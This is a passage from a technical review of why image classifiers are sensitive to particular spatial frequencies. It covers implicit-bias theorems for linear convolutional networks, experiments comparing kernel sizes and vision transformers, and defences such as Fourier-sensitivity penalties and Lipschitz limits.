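Stacking layers weakens this restriction. Ten 3 by 3 layers without activation functions act like one 21 by 21 kernel, whose response could fall to zero 1.5 cycles from its target frequency on a 32-pixel image. A deep network with small kernels therefore doesn't necessarily have broad bands.

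They also don't determine where the bands lie. Tsuzuku and Sato's four layers had the same architecture, but training alone made them sensitive to different parts of the spectrum.

### Gradient descent can favour a few frequencies

A network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method and architecture to produce some of these solutions rather than others. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works out this tendency exactly for a simplified network.

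Their network takes a row of $D$ pixels and passes it through $L-1$ convolutional layers, with circular padding and kernels as wide as the row, and then a dense layer with a single output. Without activation functions, the network reduces to one weight vector $\beta$, the end-to-end linear predictor, and its score for an image $x$ is $\beta^\top x$. A fully connected linear network also reduces to such a vector, and both architectures can represent every possible $\beta$. If they learn different predictors from the same data, the difference must come from how gradient descent changes their weights.

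The training data consist of two classes that a linear classifier can separate, with labels $y_n$ of $1$ or $-1$. With the exponential loss, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the theorems describe the direction in which $\beta$ ends up pointing. For fully connected networks of any depth, it is the direction that solves

$$\min_\beta \|\beta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n \beta^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

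which is the maximum-margin classifier. For a convolutional network, the constraints are the same, but the quantity to minimise is

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_j |\hat\beta_j|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in the predictor. With two layers, this is the plain sum of the strengths.

The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of the Fourier coefficients settle down. It holds for almost all separable datasets and starting weights, provided the steps are small enough. For networks with more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the problem, which may not be the best solution.

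The reason for the difference is that gradient descent, in this setting, leads towards solutions with small weights. Convolutions multiply frequency by frequency, so in a two-layer network $\hat\beta_j = \hat u_j \hat v_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are the weights of the two layers. The cheapest way to reach a given product is to make the two factors equal in size, and then

$$|\hat u_j|^2 + |\hat v_j|^2 = 2|\hat\beta_j|.$$

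The network therefore pays for the sum of the strengths, where a model that trains $\beta$ directly pays for the sum of their squares.

Suppose a training image contains two frequencies, with strengths 1 and 0.8, and the score has to reach 1. Minimizing the sum of the squared weights uses both frequencies, with weights of 0.61 and 0.49. Minimizing the plain sum of the weights uses only the stronger frequency, with a weight of 1. So the convolutional network learns a sparse spectrum, one with few nonzero frequencies, and the data determine which frequencies these are. If the training set were a single photograph, the predictor would use the photograph's strongest frequency, which is usually a low one.

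The preference for spectra concentrated in few frequencies becomes stronger with depth. The spectra $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ have the same Euclidean norm, but a two-layer network needs twice as much total squared weight to represent the second as the first. A four-layer network needs 2.8 times as much for the second as for the first.

### Robust to spread-out perturbations, vulnerable to single waves

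*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) proves, as a corollary, that gradient descent makes two-layer linear convolutional networks maximally robust to perturbations with bounded Fourier coefficients. This seems to contradict Tsuzuku and Sato.

Suppose that a perturbation can contain every frequency, each with a strength of at most $\epsilon$. The most it can shift the score is

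$$\epsilon \sum_j |\hat\beta_j|,$$

which is the sum that gradient descent keeps small. Among all linear classifiers that separate the training data, the network therefore approaches the one that withstands the largest $\epsilon$ without a mistake on any training image.

The two spectra above show why this doesn't conflict with sensitivity to waves. The table gives the largest possible shift in the score.

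| Perturbation | Predictor $(1,0,0,0)$ | Predictor $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $\epsilon$ at every frequency | $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| Strength $\epsilon$ at one frequency | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| Any pattern of Euclidean norm $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

If both predictors have the same margin, the sparse one withstands perturbations spread over all frequencies twice as well, but it is twice as vulnerable to the single wave that affects it most. With 1,024 frequencies instead of four, both factors become 32. Changing one pixel adds a little of every frequency, so a sparse predictor should resist it well. This fits the near-zero fool ratios that Tsuzuku and Sato found for single-pixel changes, although their networks were not linear.

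Faghri and colleagues tested the corollary on synthetic data. The two-layer network approached the maximally robust solution slowly, while a model with an explicit penalty on the sum of the strengths reached it. The theorems describe the limit of training that continues indefinitely, so ordinary training may show only part of the bias.

They also point out that the corollary does not distinguish low frequencies from high ones, but in one of their examples, a real network responded differently to the two. Their attack takes the Fourier transform of the loss gradient and gives every frequency the same strength while keeping its phase. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, a high-frequency version of the attack succeeded at 8/255, but a low-frequency version needed 50/255. Part of this gap could come from the number of frequencies in each band, since a band with fewer frequencies allows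 less total energy at the same limit per frequency.

### When the kernel is narrower than the image

Gunasekar and colleagues warned that narrower kernels could change the bias. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021) examined this effect in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* by calculating the smallest total squared weight a two-layer linear network needs to represent a given predictor. For a full-width kernel this minimum is $2\|\hat\beta\|_1$, which favours predictors with few frequencies. For a one-pixel kernel it is $2\sqrt{D}\,\|\hat\beta\|_2$, which depends on the predictor's overall size but not on which frequencies it uses.

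Kernels of intermediate width fall between these extremes. If the input has one channel and two predictors have the same Euclidean norm, their costs differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{K}$ for a kernel of $K$ pixels. On a 32-pixel row, this limit is 1.7 for a three-pixel kernel and 5.7 for a full-width one. A small kernel therefore gives a two-layer network only a weak preference for some spectra over others.

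For a two-pixel kernel, Jagadeesan and colleagues found the cost

$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1} \sum_j \frac{|\hat\beta_j|^2}{1 + \alpha\cos(2\pi j/D)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the shape of the kernel. It is positive when the two weights have the same sign, which blurs the image, and negative when they have opposite signs, which brings out differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty on a predictor is 29% lower at frequency 0 than at frequency $D/4$, and it is just as low at the highest frequency, $D/2$. This kernel therefore favours both ends of the spectrum equally over the middle.

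Which frequencies the network becomes sensitive to then depends on the data, as *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows for a two-pixel kernel and a single training example. The network learns a filter that passes low frequencies if neighbouring pixels in the example tend to have the same sign, and high frequencies if they tend to have opposite signs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a photograph would normally produce a low-frequency filter.

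No comparably simple formula is known for wider kernels that are still narrower than the image. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021), which extends the full-width result to networks with other built-in symmetries, leaves this case for future work and notes that it may have no closed-form solution.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. The total squared weight of the trained networks was about 10.6 with 1 by 1 kernels, 4.9 with 3 by 3 kernels and 3.9 with 8 by 8 kernels. Changing the number of output channels from one to eight made almost no difference. Kernel size therefore affected the solution far more than channel count on this task, as their theory predicts for single-channel images.

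### Do small kernels lead to high frequencies?

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose that small kernels push networks towards high frequencies, and that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency as a result. They compared four architectures on CIFAR-10:

- fully connected networks
- convolutional networks with full-width kernels
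- local convolutional networks, with kernels smaller than the image
- locally connected networks, which have the same small kernels but learn separate weights at each position

They trained eight kinds of model (each architecture with and without ReLU), using one or three hidden layers. For each model, they measured the spectra of its predictor (for ReLU networks, the gradient with respect to the image) and of the perturbations from PGD and other attacks.

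Attacks on the local convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, with or without ReLU, and more depth increased it. Attacks on the locally connected networks had less, particularly when the networks were deep. These networks are a better control than Tsuzuku and Sato's fully connected network, because they separate the effect of weight sharing from that of kernel size. The result suggests that small kernels lead to high frequencies only when all positions share them. However, the networks also differed in accuracy, with 35% for the locally connected linear network and 41% for the local convolutional one. Ortega Caro and colleagues also measured optimised attacks instead of the errors that single waves cause, so they didn't directly test the sensitivity shown in Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps.

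Their measurements also show how far the bias towards few frequencies extends. Dividing the sum of a spectrum's strengths by its Euclidean norm gives a rough measure of how spread out it is, with lower values for sparser spectra. For the linear networks, the reported averages give these ratios:

| Linear network | Predictor, 1 hidden layer | Predictor, 3 hidden layers | Attack, 1 hidden layer | Attack, 3 hidden layers |
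|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width convolution | 2.9 | 2.7 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| Fully connected | 4.1 | 3.9 | 24.4 | 24.2 |
| Local convolution | 5.2 | 4.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

The full-width networks are the sparsest, as Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem predicts, but the local convolutional networks are less sparse than the fully connected ones. With ReLU, the attack spectra follow the same order, and the ratios for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are slightly higher, at 27.9. The preference for few frequencies therefore doesn't extend to the small kernels that classifiers use in practice, so it can't explain why those classifiers are sensitive to waves.

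The spectra of the predictors and the attacks were fairly weakly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50, even though the best attack on a linear two-class model, for a given Euclidean norm, is proportional to the weights. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that a successful attack may use only some of the directions to which a network is sensitive. The choice of norm could also weaken the correlation, because the best attack under a maximum-norm limit uses only the signs of the weights, which can have quite a different spectrum from the weights.

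Researchers tested the effect of kernel size directly by training linear convolutional networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with kernels ranging from 3 by 3 to the full 32 by 32 pixels. Smaller kernels gave the filters a larger share of high-frequency energy, and the differences between kernel sizes grew in later layers.

### Hiding a signal in the images

Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested which frequencies networks could learn to use. They added a faint pattern, different for each class, to the Fourier spectrum of every training and test image. A network that picked up the pattern could classify the images without recognising anything in them.

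In the first version, the pattern occupied a random 20% or 10% of the frequencies.

| Network | No pattern | 20% of frequencies | 10% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-width, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Local, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Local, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

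When the pattern used fewer frequencies, the full-width networks became more accurate and the other networks became less accurate. This is good evidence that full-width networks favour sparse spectra even with ReLU. But the local convolutional networks were the most accurate in every case, despite having the least sparse predictors, so they must have some other advantage in finding the pattern.

The second version put the pattern in a ring of low, middle or high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues chose strengths of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 to give each band a similar signal-to-noise ratio. All the networks in this test were linear.

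| Network | Hidden layers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Local convolution | 1 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
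| Local convolution | 3 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

Linear networks classify about 41% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the deep full-width network made almost no use of the high-frequency pattern. The deep local network used that pattern almost perfectly and did nearly as well with the middle-frequency one. The test shows that local convolutions can learn weak signals at middle and high frequencies that other networks miss. It can't show whether they prefer high frequencies, because every network found the low-frequency pattern.

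The speed of learning may explain this. In a full-width network, each layer has a separate coefficient for every frequency. Each coefficient grows separately, at a rate proportional to the signal at its frequency, so it grows slowly where the signal is weak. In a small shared kernel, a few weights set the gain for all frequencies, so a filter like $(-1, 2, -1)$ amplifies every high frequency at once, and further layers multiply the effect. A locally connected network has to learn the filter again at every position. This explanation would account for the large effect of depth, but Ortega Caro and colleagues didn't test it.

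### Vision transformers

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to test whether avoiding convolutions changes the spectrum of attacks. They used patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. All three transformers reached about 80% accuracy, so they stopped training a ResNet-18 at about the same accuracy for comparison. Attacks on the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than attacks on the ResNet, which agrees with the comparison of architectures in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation*. Among the transformers, attacks had higher frequencies when the patches were smaller.

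Transformers still contain one layer that acts like a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size, because it turns each patch into a vector using the same weights. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the attacks moved to lower frequencies for all three patch sizes. The version with 4-pixel patches is the fairest test, because its accuracy barely changed (80.1% with shared weights and 80.2% without). Comparing the two transformers is more convincing than the comparison with ResNet-18, because they differ only in whether one layer shares weights.

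### The uncertainty principle doesn't favour high frequencies

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. They claim that concentrating each filter's energy in a smaller area increases the share of high-frequency energy in the filters' combined response. The proof relies on the uncertainty principle, which prevents a filter from being narrow in both space and frequency.

The uncertainty principle forces a small filter to respond to a wide range of frequencies, but its response need not be strongest at high ones. The filter $(1,1,1)$ has its largest gain at frequency zero, and on a long row of pixels 92% of its energy lies in the lower half of the frequency range. A single weight, the narrowest possible filter, has the same gain at every frequency.

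Kernel size alone doesn't determine whether a filter is more sensitive to low or high frequencies. Reversing the sign of every second weight shifts the filter's frequency response by $N/2$, which swaps low and high frequencies, but leaves its size unchanged. For example, it turns $(1,1,1)$ into $(1,-1,1)$, which is most sensitive to alternating pixels. So for every small filter that favours high frequencies, another of the same size favours low frequencies to the same degree.

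The step from one filter to several also contains an error. A filter's low-frequency share is the norm of the low-frequency part of its spectrum divided by the norm of the whole spectrum. According to the proof, a combined filter's share can't exceed the product of the individual shares. The share for $(1,1,1)$ is 0.96, so applying the filter twice should give at most 0.92, but the combined filter, $(1,2,3,2,1)$, has a share of 0.996. The inequality in the proof bounds the low-frequency part correctly but doesn't account for the norm of the whole spectrum, which can also shrink.

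A three-weight filter can have at most 66% of its energy in the lowest quarter of the frequency range, while a full-width filter can have all of it there. So if photographs lead full-width networks to learn low-frequency filters, small kernels must let more high frequencies through. By the same reasoning, narrowing a high-frequency filter would move some of its energy to lower frequencies.

This leakage might explain some of the effect of kernel size in shallow networks, but it can't explain why depth increased the effect. Stacking low-pass filters removes high frequencies more thoroughly, as the example of $(1,2,3,2,1)$ shows. The deep local networks must therefore have learned filters that amplify high frequencies, and the uncertainty principle doesn't explain why they would.

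### What the training data contribute

The reason may be the training data. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same differences between architectures on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but none of these differences on MNIST. They attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. Adding waves to the images also had little effect on three of the four networks that Tsuzuku and Sato trained on MNIST. The same architecture can therefore have very different sensitivities depending on what it learns to classify.

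A classifier trained on photographs can become sensitive to high frequencies because photographs have weak content at those frequencies. Suppose two classes differ on average by 1 at a low frequency, where individual images vary with a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.1 at a high frequency, where the standard deviation is 1. The difference is a tenth of the standard deviation in both cases, so the two frequencies are equally informative. If the variation is normal and independent, the best linear classifier weights each frequency in proportion to the difference divided by the variance, which is 0.01 for the low frequency and 0.1 for the high one. The classifier is therefore ten times as sensitive to the high frequency. This is an example of the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin describe, in which a classifier relies on directions where the data barely vary.

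This argument applies to any architecture that learns to use the weak signal. The architecture probably affects how easily gradient descent finds that signal, and the hidden-pattern experiment shows that local convolutions have a large advantage in finding it. On MNIST this advantage would make little difference, because the high frequencies contain little worth learning.

### How training changes the spectrum

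Sensitivity to high frequencies also takes time to develop. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at several points during training on CIFAR-10. Early on, successful perturbations were relatively large and mostly low-frequency. As accuracy improved, they became smaller and moved to higher frequencies. This result makes the comparison with transformers more convincing, because stopping the ResNet-18 early probably kept its attacks at lower frequencies than full training would have.

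Ortega Caro and colleagues connect this shift with the frequency principle, the observation that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. But "frequency" in that principle usually refers to how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes, not to the width of stripes in an image. The hidden-pattern results suggest a simpler explanation: low-frequency signals in photographs are stronger and so train the weights faster.

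Training can also change which frequencies a network is sensitive to, even if the architecture stays the same. Yin and colleagues, for example, removed much of a network's sensitivity to high frequencies by adding noise to the training images. Local convolutions therefore make high-frequency sensitivity more likely on photographs but don't guarantee it.

None of these results fully explains why the most harmful waves on ImageNet have middle frequencies. The theorems cover linear networks, and Ortega Caro and colleagues used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, on which the finest stripes have only 16 cycles. The highest frequencies in ImageNet photographs may contain too little useful information for networks to learn to amplify them, as seems to happen on MNIST. A test would be to add high-frequency patterns that identify the class to ImageNet images and check whether the peak of the heat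 map moves towards those frequencies.

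## Does changing the sensitive frequencies make a network robust?

If sensitivity to particular frequencies makes a network vulnerable, moving or reducing that sensitivity should make the network more robust. Experiments support this for single waves and for blur. Against worst-case attacks, in which an attacker optimises a separate small perturbation for each image, changing the sensitive frequencies has helped only modestly and has sometimes made networks less robust.

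### Measuring sensitivity with the gradient

Drawing a heat map requires testing one frequency at a time. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) computes a similar profile from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which takes one backward pass per image.

To find how fast the loss $J$ rises with the strength of each wave, write the image as $x = Qc$, where $Q$ is the matrix of normalised waves and $c$ lists how much of each wave the image contains. The chain rule then gives

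$$\nabla_c J = Q^* \nabla_x J.$$

The matrix $Q$ is unitary, meaning $Q^*$ is its inverse, so the gradient with respect to the waves is the Fourier transform of the ordinary gradient. This wouldn't work in a basis that isn't unitary. For example, doubling the length of a basis vector would halve its coefficient in an image, but the loss would change twice as fast with that coefficient.

Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform and square the magnitudes. They add up the squares within each ring of frequencies at the same distance from zero and divide by the total, leaving out frequency zero. This gives the share $P_k$ of the network's sensitivity in ring $k$, which they average over 1,000 images.

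Ordinary ImageNet networks generally had their largest shares at middle frequencies, which agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps. The peak was at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low ones on SVHN. Outer rings contain more frequencies than inner ones, so even a network equally sensitive to every frequency would have a profile that rose until the rings reached the edge of the spectrum. The high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with the almost uniform sensitivity that Yin and colleagues found. Averaging over the colour channels can also hide sensitivity to coloured stripes, just as testing only grey waves does.

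### Moving the sensitivity

Krishnamachari and colleagues also use the shares during training, by adding a penalty to the loss. To make a network sensitive mainly to low frequencies, they minimise

$$J(x) + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The limit $N/6$ is about 5 cycles on a CIFAR-10 image and 37 on a 224-pixel one. A second version penalises everything outside the middle band, from $N/6$ to $N/3$, and a third penalises everything below $N/3$. A fourth rewards spreading the sensitivity evenly over the rings. The penalty depends on a gradient, so training needs an extra backward pass.

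This is a better test than training on filtered images, because the network still trains on whole images. A ResNet-50 trained on only the middle frequencies of CIFAR-10 classified 33.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 90.6% for one trained with the middle-frequency penalty.

To check the effect on robustness to single waves, the group added a wave of each frequency in turn to the test images, with a Euclidean norm of 3. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on clean images and on images with a wave, the latter averaged over all frequencies.

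| Penalty | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, wave | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, wave | SVHN, clean | SVHN, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 40.8 | 76.2 | 22.3 | 96.4 | 81.9 |
| Towards low | 87.1 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 33.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 |
| Towards middle | 90.6 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.6 | 93.1 | 77.1 |
| Towards even | 87.9 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 21.6 | 96.4 | 78.3 |

The middle-frequency penalty raised accuracy by about 20 points on both CIFAR datasets, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 points. On SVHN, only the low-frequency penalty helped. Heat maps showed that each network had become most sensitive to the frequencies its penalty favoured, so training can change a network's sensitivity to waves.

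A network that is sensitive to only a few waves can look robust when the results are averaged over all waves. For example, only about 9% of the frequencies on a 32 by 32 grid lie within $N/6$ of zero. A network sensitive to those alone would resist more than 90% of the waves, but an attacker who knew this could choose one of the waves it doesn't resist. The averages therefore show robustness to a random wave, which is a weaker property than robustness to the most harmful wave.

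### Blur, snow and fog

Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on images with common corruptions at the benchmark's second severity level. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the corruptions.

| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Towards low, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 84.4 | 63.4 | 52.1 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
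| Towards low, $\lambda = 1$ | 83.8 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Towards middle, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 86.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| Towards middle, $\lambda = 1$ | 85.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| Towards high, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 87.3 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Towards high, $\lambda = 1$ | 86.9 | 56.3 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| Towards even, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 88.5 | 65.8 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
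| Towards even, $\lambda = 1$ | 85.5 | 62.3 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 84.8 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The results for blur fit the idea that the sensitive frequencies matter. Blur removes fine detail, and accuracy on blurred images rose steadily as the penalty pushed the network harder towards low frequencies. Pushing it hard towards high frequencies lowered accuracy. The effect was even clearer on CIFAR-10 when the test images kept only frequencies within 5 cycles of zero. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 18.6%, while the low-frequency network still reached 78.3%.

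On snow, however, the penalties towards low, middle and high frequencies all raised accuracy by between 5 and 6 points at $\lambda = 0.5$. Because the three networks are sensitive to such different frequencies, the location of their sensitivity can't explain the gain they share. The penalty may help in some more general way, as many constraints on training do.

The fog results are hard to interpret. With the even-spread penalty, accuracy rose by 15 points at $\lambda = 0.5$ but fell by 4 at $\lambda = 1$. The table has only one number for each setting, so some of this difference could be due to variation between training runs.

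Low-frequency sensitivity alone doesn't seem to explain why adversarially trained networks do badly on fog and contrast, though Yin and colleagues had suggested that they do badly on fog because they depend more on low frequencies. The low-frequency penalty also makes a network most sensitive to low frequencies, yet accuracy hardly changed on fog and rose slightly on contrast. The adversarially trained network lost 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast. These results fit better with the idea that adversarially trained networks have learned to ignore faint patterns.

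### Why moving the sensitivity needn't stop an attack

Krishnamachari and colleagues report the spectra of PGD attacks on their regularised networks, but not how accurate the networks are under adversarial attack. The spectra shifted with the networks' sensitivity. For example, attacks on the middle-frequency network had most of their energy at middle frequencies.

The linear approximation predicts this move and also predicts that it won't help much. The smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has a Euclidean length equal to the margin divided by the length of the gradient. A unitary Fourier transform preserves length, so this distance doesn't depend on which frequencies make up the gradient. Suppose training changes a classifier's sensitivity to two waves from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{5}$ in both cases. If the margin is also the same, an attack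 of the same size still succeeds by using more of the first wave and less of the second.

The penalty acts only on the shares $P_k$, which add up to 1 however long the gradient is, so the gradient can stay the same length or even grow. To withstand worst-case attacks, a network needs a smaller gradient relative to its margin.

The spectrum could matter slightly more for attacks with a limited maximum norm, because the distance then depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For gradients of the same Euclidean length, this sum is only about 13% larger for a pure wave than for random normal values.

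### Limiting how much each layer can amplify

A more direct defence is to limit the amplification itself. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of how sensitive a network's outputs are to small input changes in the worst case. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

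for every $x$ and $\delta$. For a convolution, this is the largest singular value, which is the gain of its most amplified wave when the stride is 1 and the padding circular. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so in a plain stack of layers the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network.

Such a bound can guarantee robustness. If the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$ and the highest logit exceeds every other by at least $m$, no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the label, whatever frequencies it contains.

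Senderovich and colleagues tested this on LipConvNet, an architecture designed so that every layer has a constant of 1. Their best 20-layer version classified 78.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 65.6% of the images, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct under any perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to 36/255, or 0.14. The layers reach a constant of 1 only approximately, so this bound may not be exact. The waves that Tsuzuku and Sato added to CIFAR-10 images had a norm of about 1.5, roughly eleven times as large. An ordinary WideResNet in Senderovich's study classified 95.5% of clean images correctly, so a guarantee against very small perturbations came with a drop of about 17 points in accuracy.

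Limiting the Lipschitz constants of the convolutions in an ordinary network gives no useful guarantee. With a skip connection, a block whose convolutions have a combined constant of 1 can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks in sequence can have a constant of 1,024. Batch normalisation can also undo the limit, because scaling down a whole convolution that feeds directly into it barely changes the normalised output during training.

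Senderovich and colleagues compared two ways of limiting the singular values of a WideResNet. Clipping, which Sedghi and colleagues used, caps the singular values and so flattens the peaks in a layer's frequency response. Division scales down the whole layer and also limits the batch normalisation layers. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and on images with common corruptions.

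| Limit | Clean | AutoAttack | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 54.2 | 72.9 |
| Clipping at 1 | 95.3 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
| Clipping at 2 | 96.0 | 55.8 | 73.3 |
| Division | 95.2 | 53.4 | 72.9 |

No method changed any of these figures by more than 1.6 points, and the tighter clipping did slightly worse under attack than no clipping. On CIFAR-100, clipping at 2 raised accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 28.2% but lowered it on corrupted images from 49.0% to 47.7%. Clipping the whole network took 6.2 minutes, compared with 0.6 seconds for dividing, and the group repeated the clipping every 100 training steps. Splitting the layers into smaller convolutions made clipping two to four times as fast.

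The benefit was larger on VGG-19, which has no skip connections. Senderovich and colleagues suggest that convolutions matter less in a residual network because they only add corrections to a signal that the skip connections already carry.

Even in LipConvNet, a smaller Lipschitz constant didn't mean a more robust network. The compressed layers in this version are only approximately orthogonal, and a penalty controls how close to orthogonal they are. In a 20-layer network, strengthening the penalty reduced the largest sensitivity measured on test images from 0.91 to 0.57. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 35.9% to 31.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 75.7%. The margins had presumably shrunk even more than the sensitivity. Halving all of a network's logits halves its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, so the constant is of little use for judging robustness without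 the margins.

### Networks trained to match the brain

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequencies a network relies on explain a known gain in robustness. Earlier work had shown that a network withstands attacks better if its second-to-last layer also has to match human brain scans. The scans came from seven regions of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas people use to recognise objects. Matching later regions gave larger gains. Matching random signals, or brain responses to the wrong images, did not give the same benefit.

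One proposed reason is that matching the brain makes networks rely less on fine detail. Another is that it makes them rely on a narrow middle band, 28 to 56 cycles per image, that people seem to need to recognise objects. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues measured the share of energy in each frequency band of successful PGD perturbations. They then compared each band's share with the gain in robustness across ten networks, including the controls.

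| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Shao and colleagues tested whether the middle band's strong correlation of 0.98 reflected a causal effect by training new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet categories, without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band. This moves each frequency's stripes to random positions without changing their strength, so only the chosen band still shows the object's shape. They trained five networks for each setting and attacked them at seven strengths from 1/255 to 7/255.

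The training shifted the networks' attack spectra towards the chosen band, as intended. But networks pushed towards the middle band became less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Pushing networks towards both the middle band and the lowest frequencies also made them less robust. Pushing them towards low frequencies alone either had no effect on robustness or improved it slightly.

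They also tried the reverse, scrambling only one band. Scrambling the middle band lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more, so the middle band isn't uniquely necessary either.

The middle-band result is less certain because the formula for the mask meant to protect this band, from 28 to 56 cycles, gives a mask that barely overlaps with it. The formula centres the mask at $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 cycles, and at half its height the mask runs from 16 to 32 cycles. If the experiments used this mask, they mostly tested the band below the intended one. The measured spectra did rise in the intended band, though, so the mistake may only be in the written formula.

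Comparing the sizes of the shifts suggests that low frequencies are not the main cause of robustness. In networks trained under matched conditions, low-frequency training shifted the spectrum two to four times as far as matching the brain did. Yet the network pushed towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the seven brain-matched networks. A network trained with a mixture of broader low-frequency masks did better, equalling the one matched to LO, the sixth of the seven brain regions in the paper's order. That gain is not negligible, but the LO network was just as robust with hardly any shift towards low frequencies, so something else must explain most of its robustness.

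Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the network arranges its internal representations, with each category in a more compact region that is easier to separate from the others. The change in frequencies would then be a side effect. They also point out that altering the training images is only one way to change what a network relies on. An earlier study built a fixed low-pass filter into the front of a network and found better robustness. But such a filter also changes the gradients that attacks use, so the improvement may have come mostly from weaker attacks.

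### Different spectra, same attack success

The architectures that Ortega Caro and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 had clearly different attack spectra, but the attacks succeeded on nearly every image for all of them. PGD with 1,000 steps and a limit of 8/255 succeeded on 100% of images for 16 of the 18 networks, and on 99.7% and 99.9% for the other two, which were transformers.

An attack this strong can't rank the networks, because its success rate is close to the maximum on nearly all of them. One architecture might still withstand perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 better than another, and its spectrum might be part of the reason. The networks' clean accuracies also ranged from 35% to 92%, so a comparison at lower strengths would have to account for how close each network's answers were to changing before the attack.
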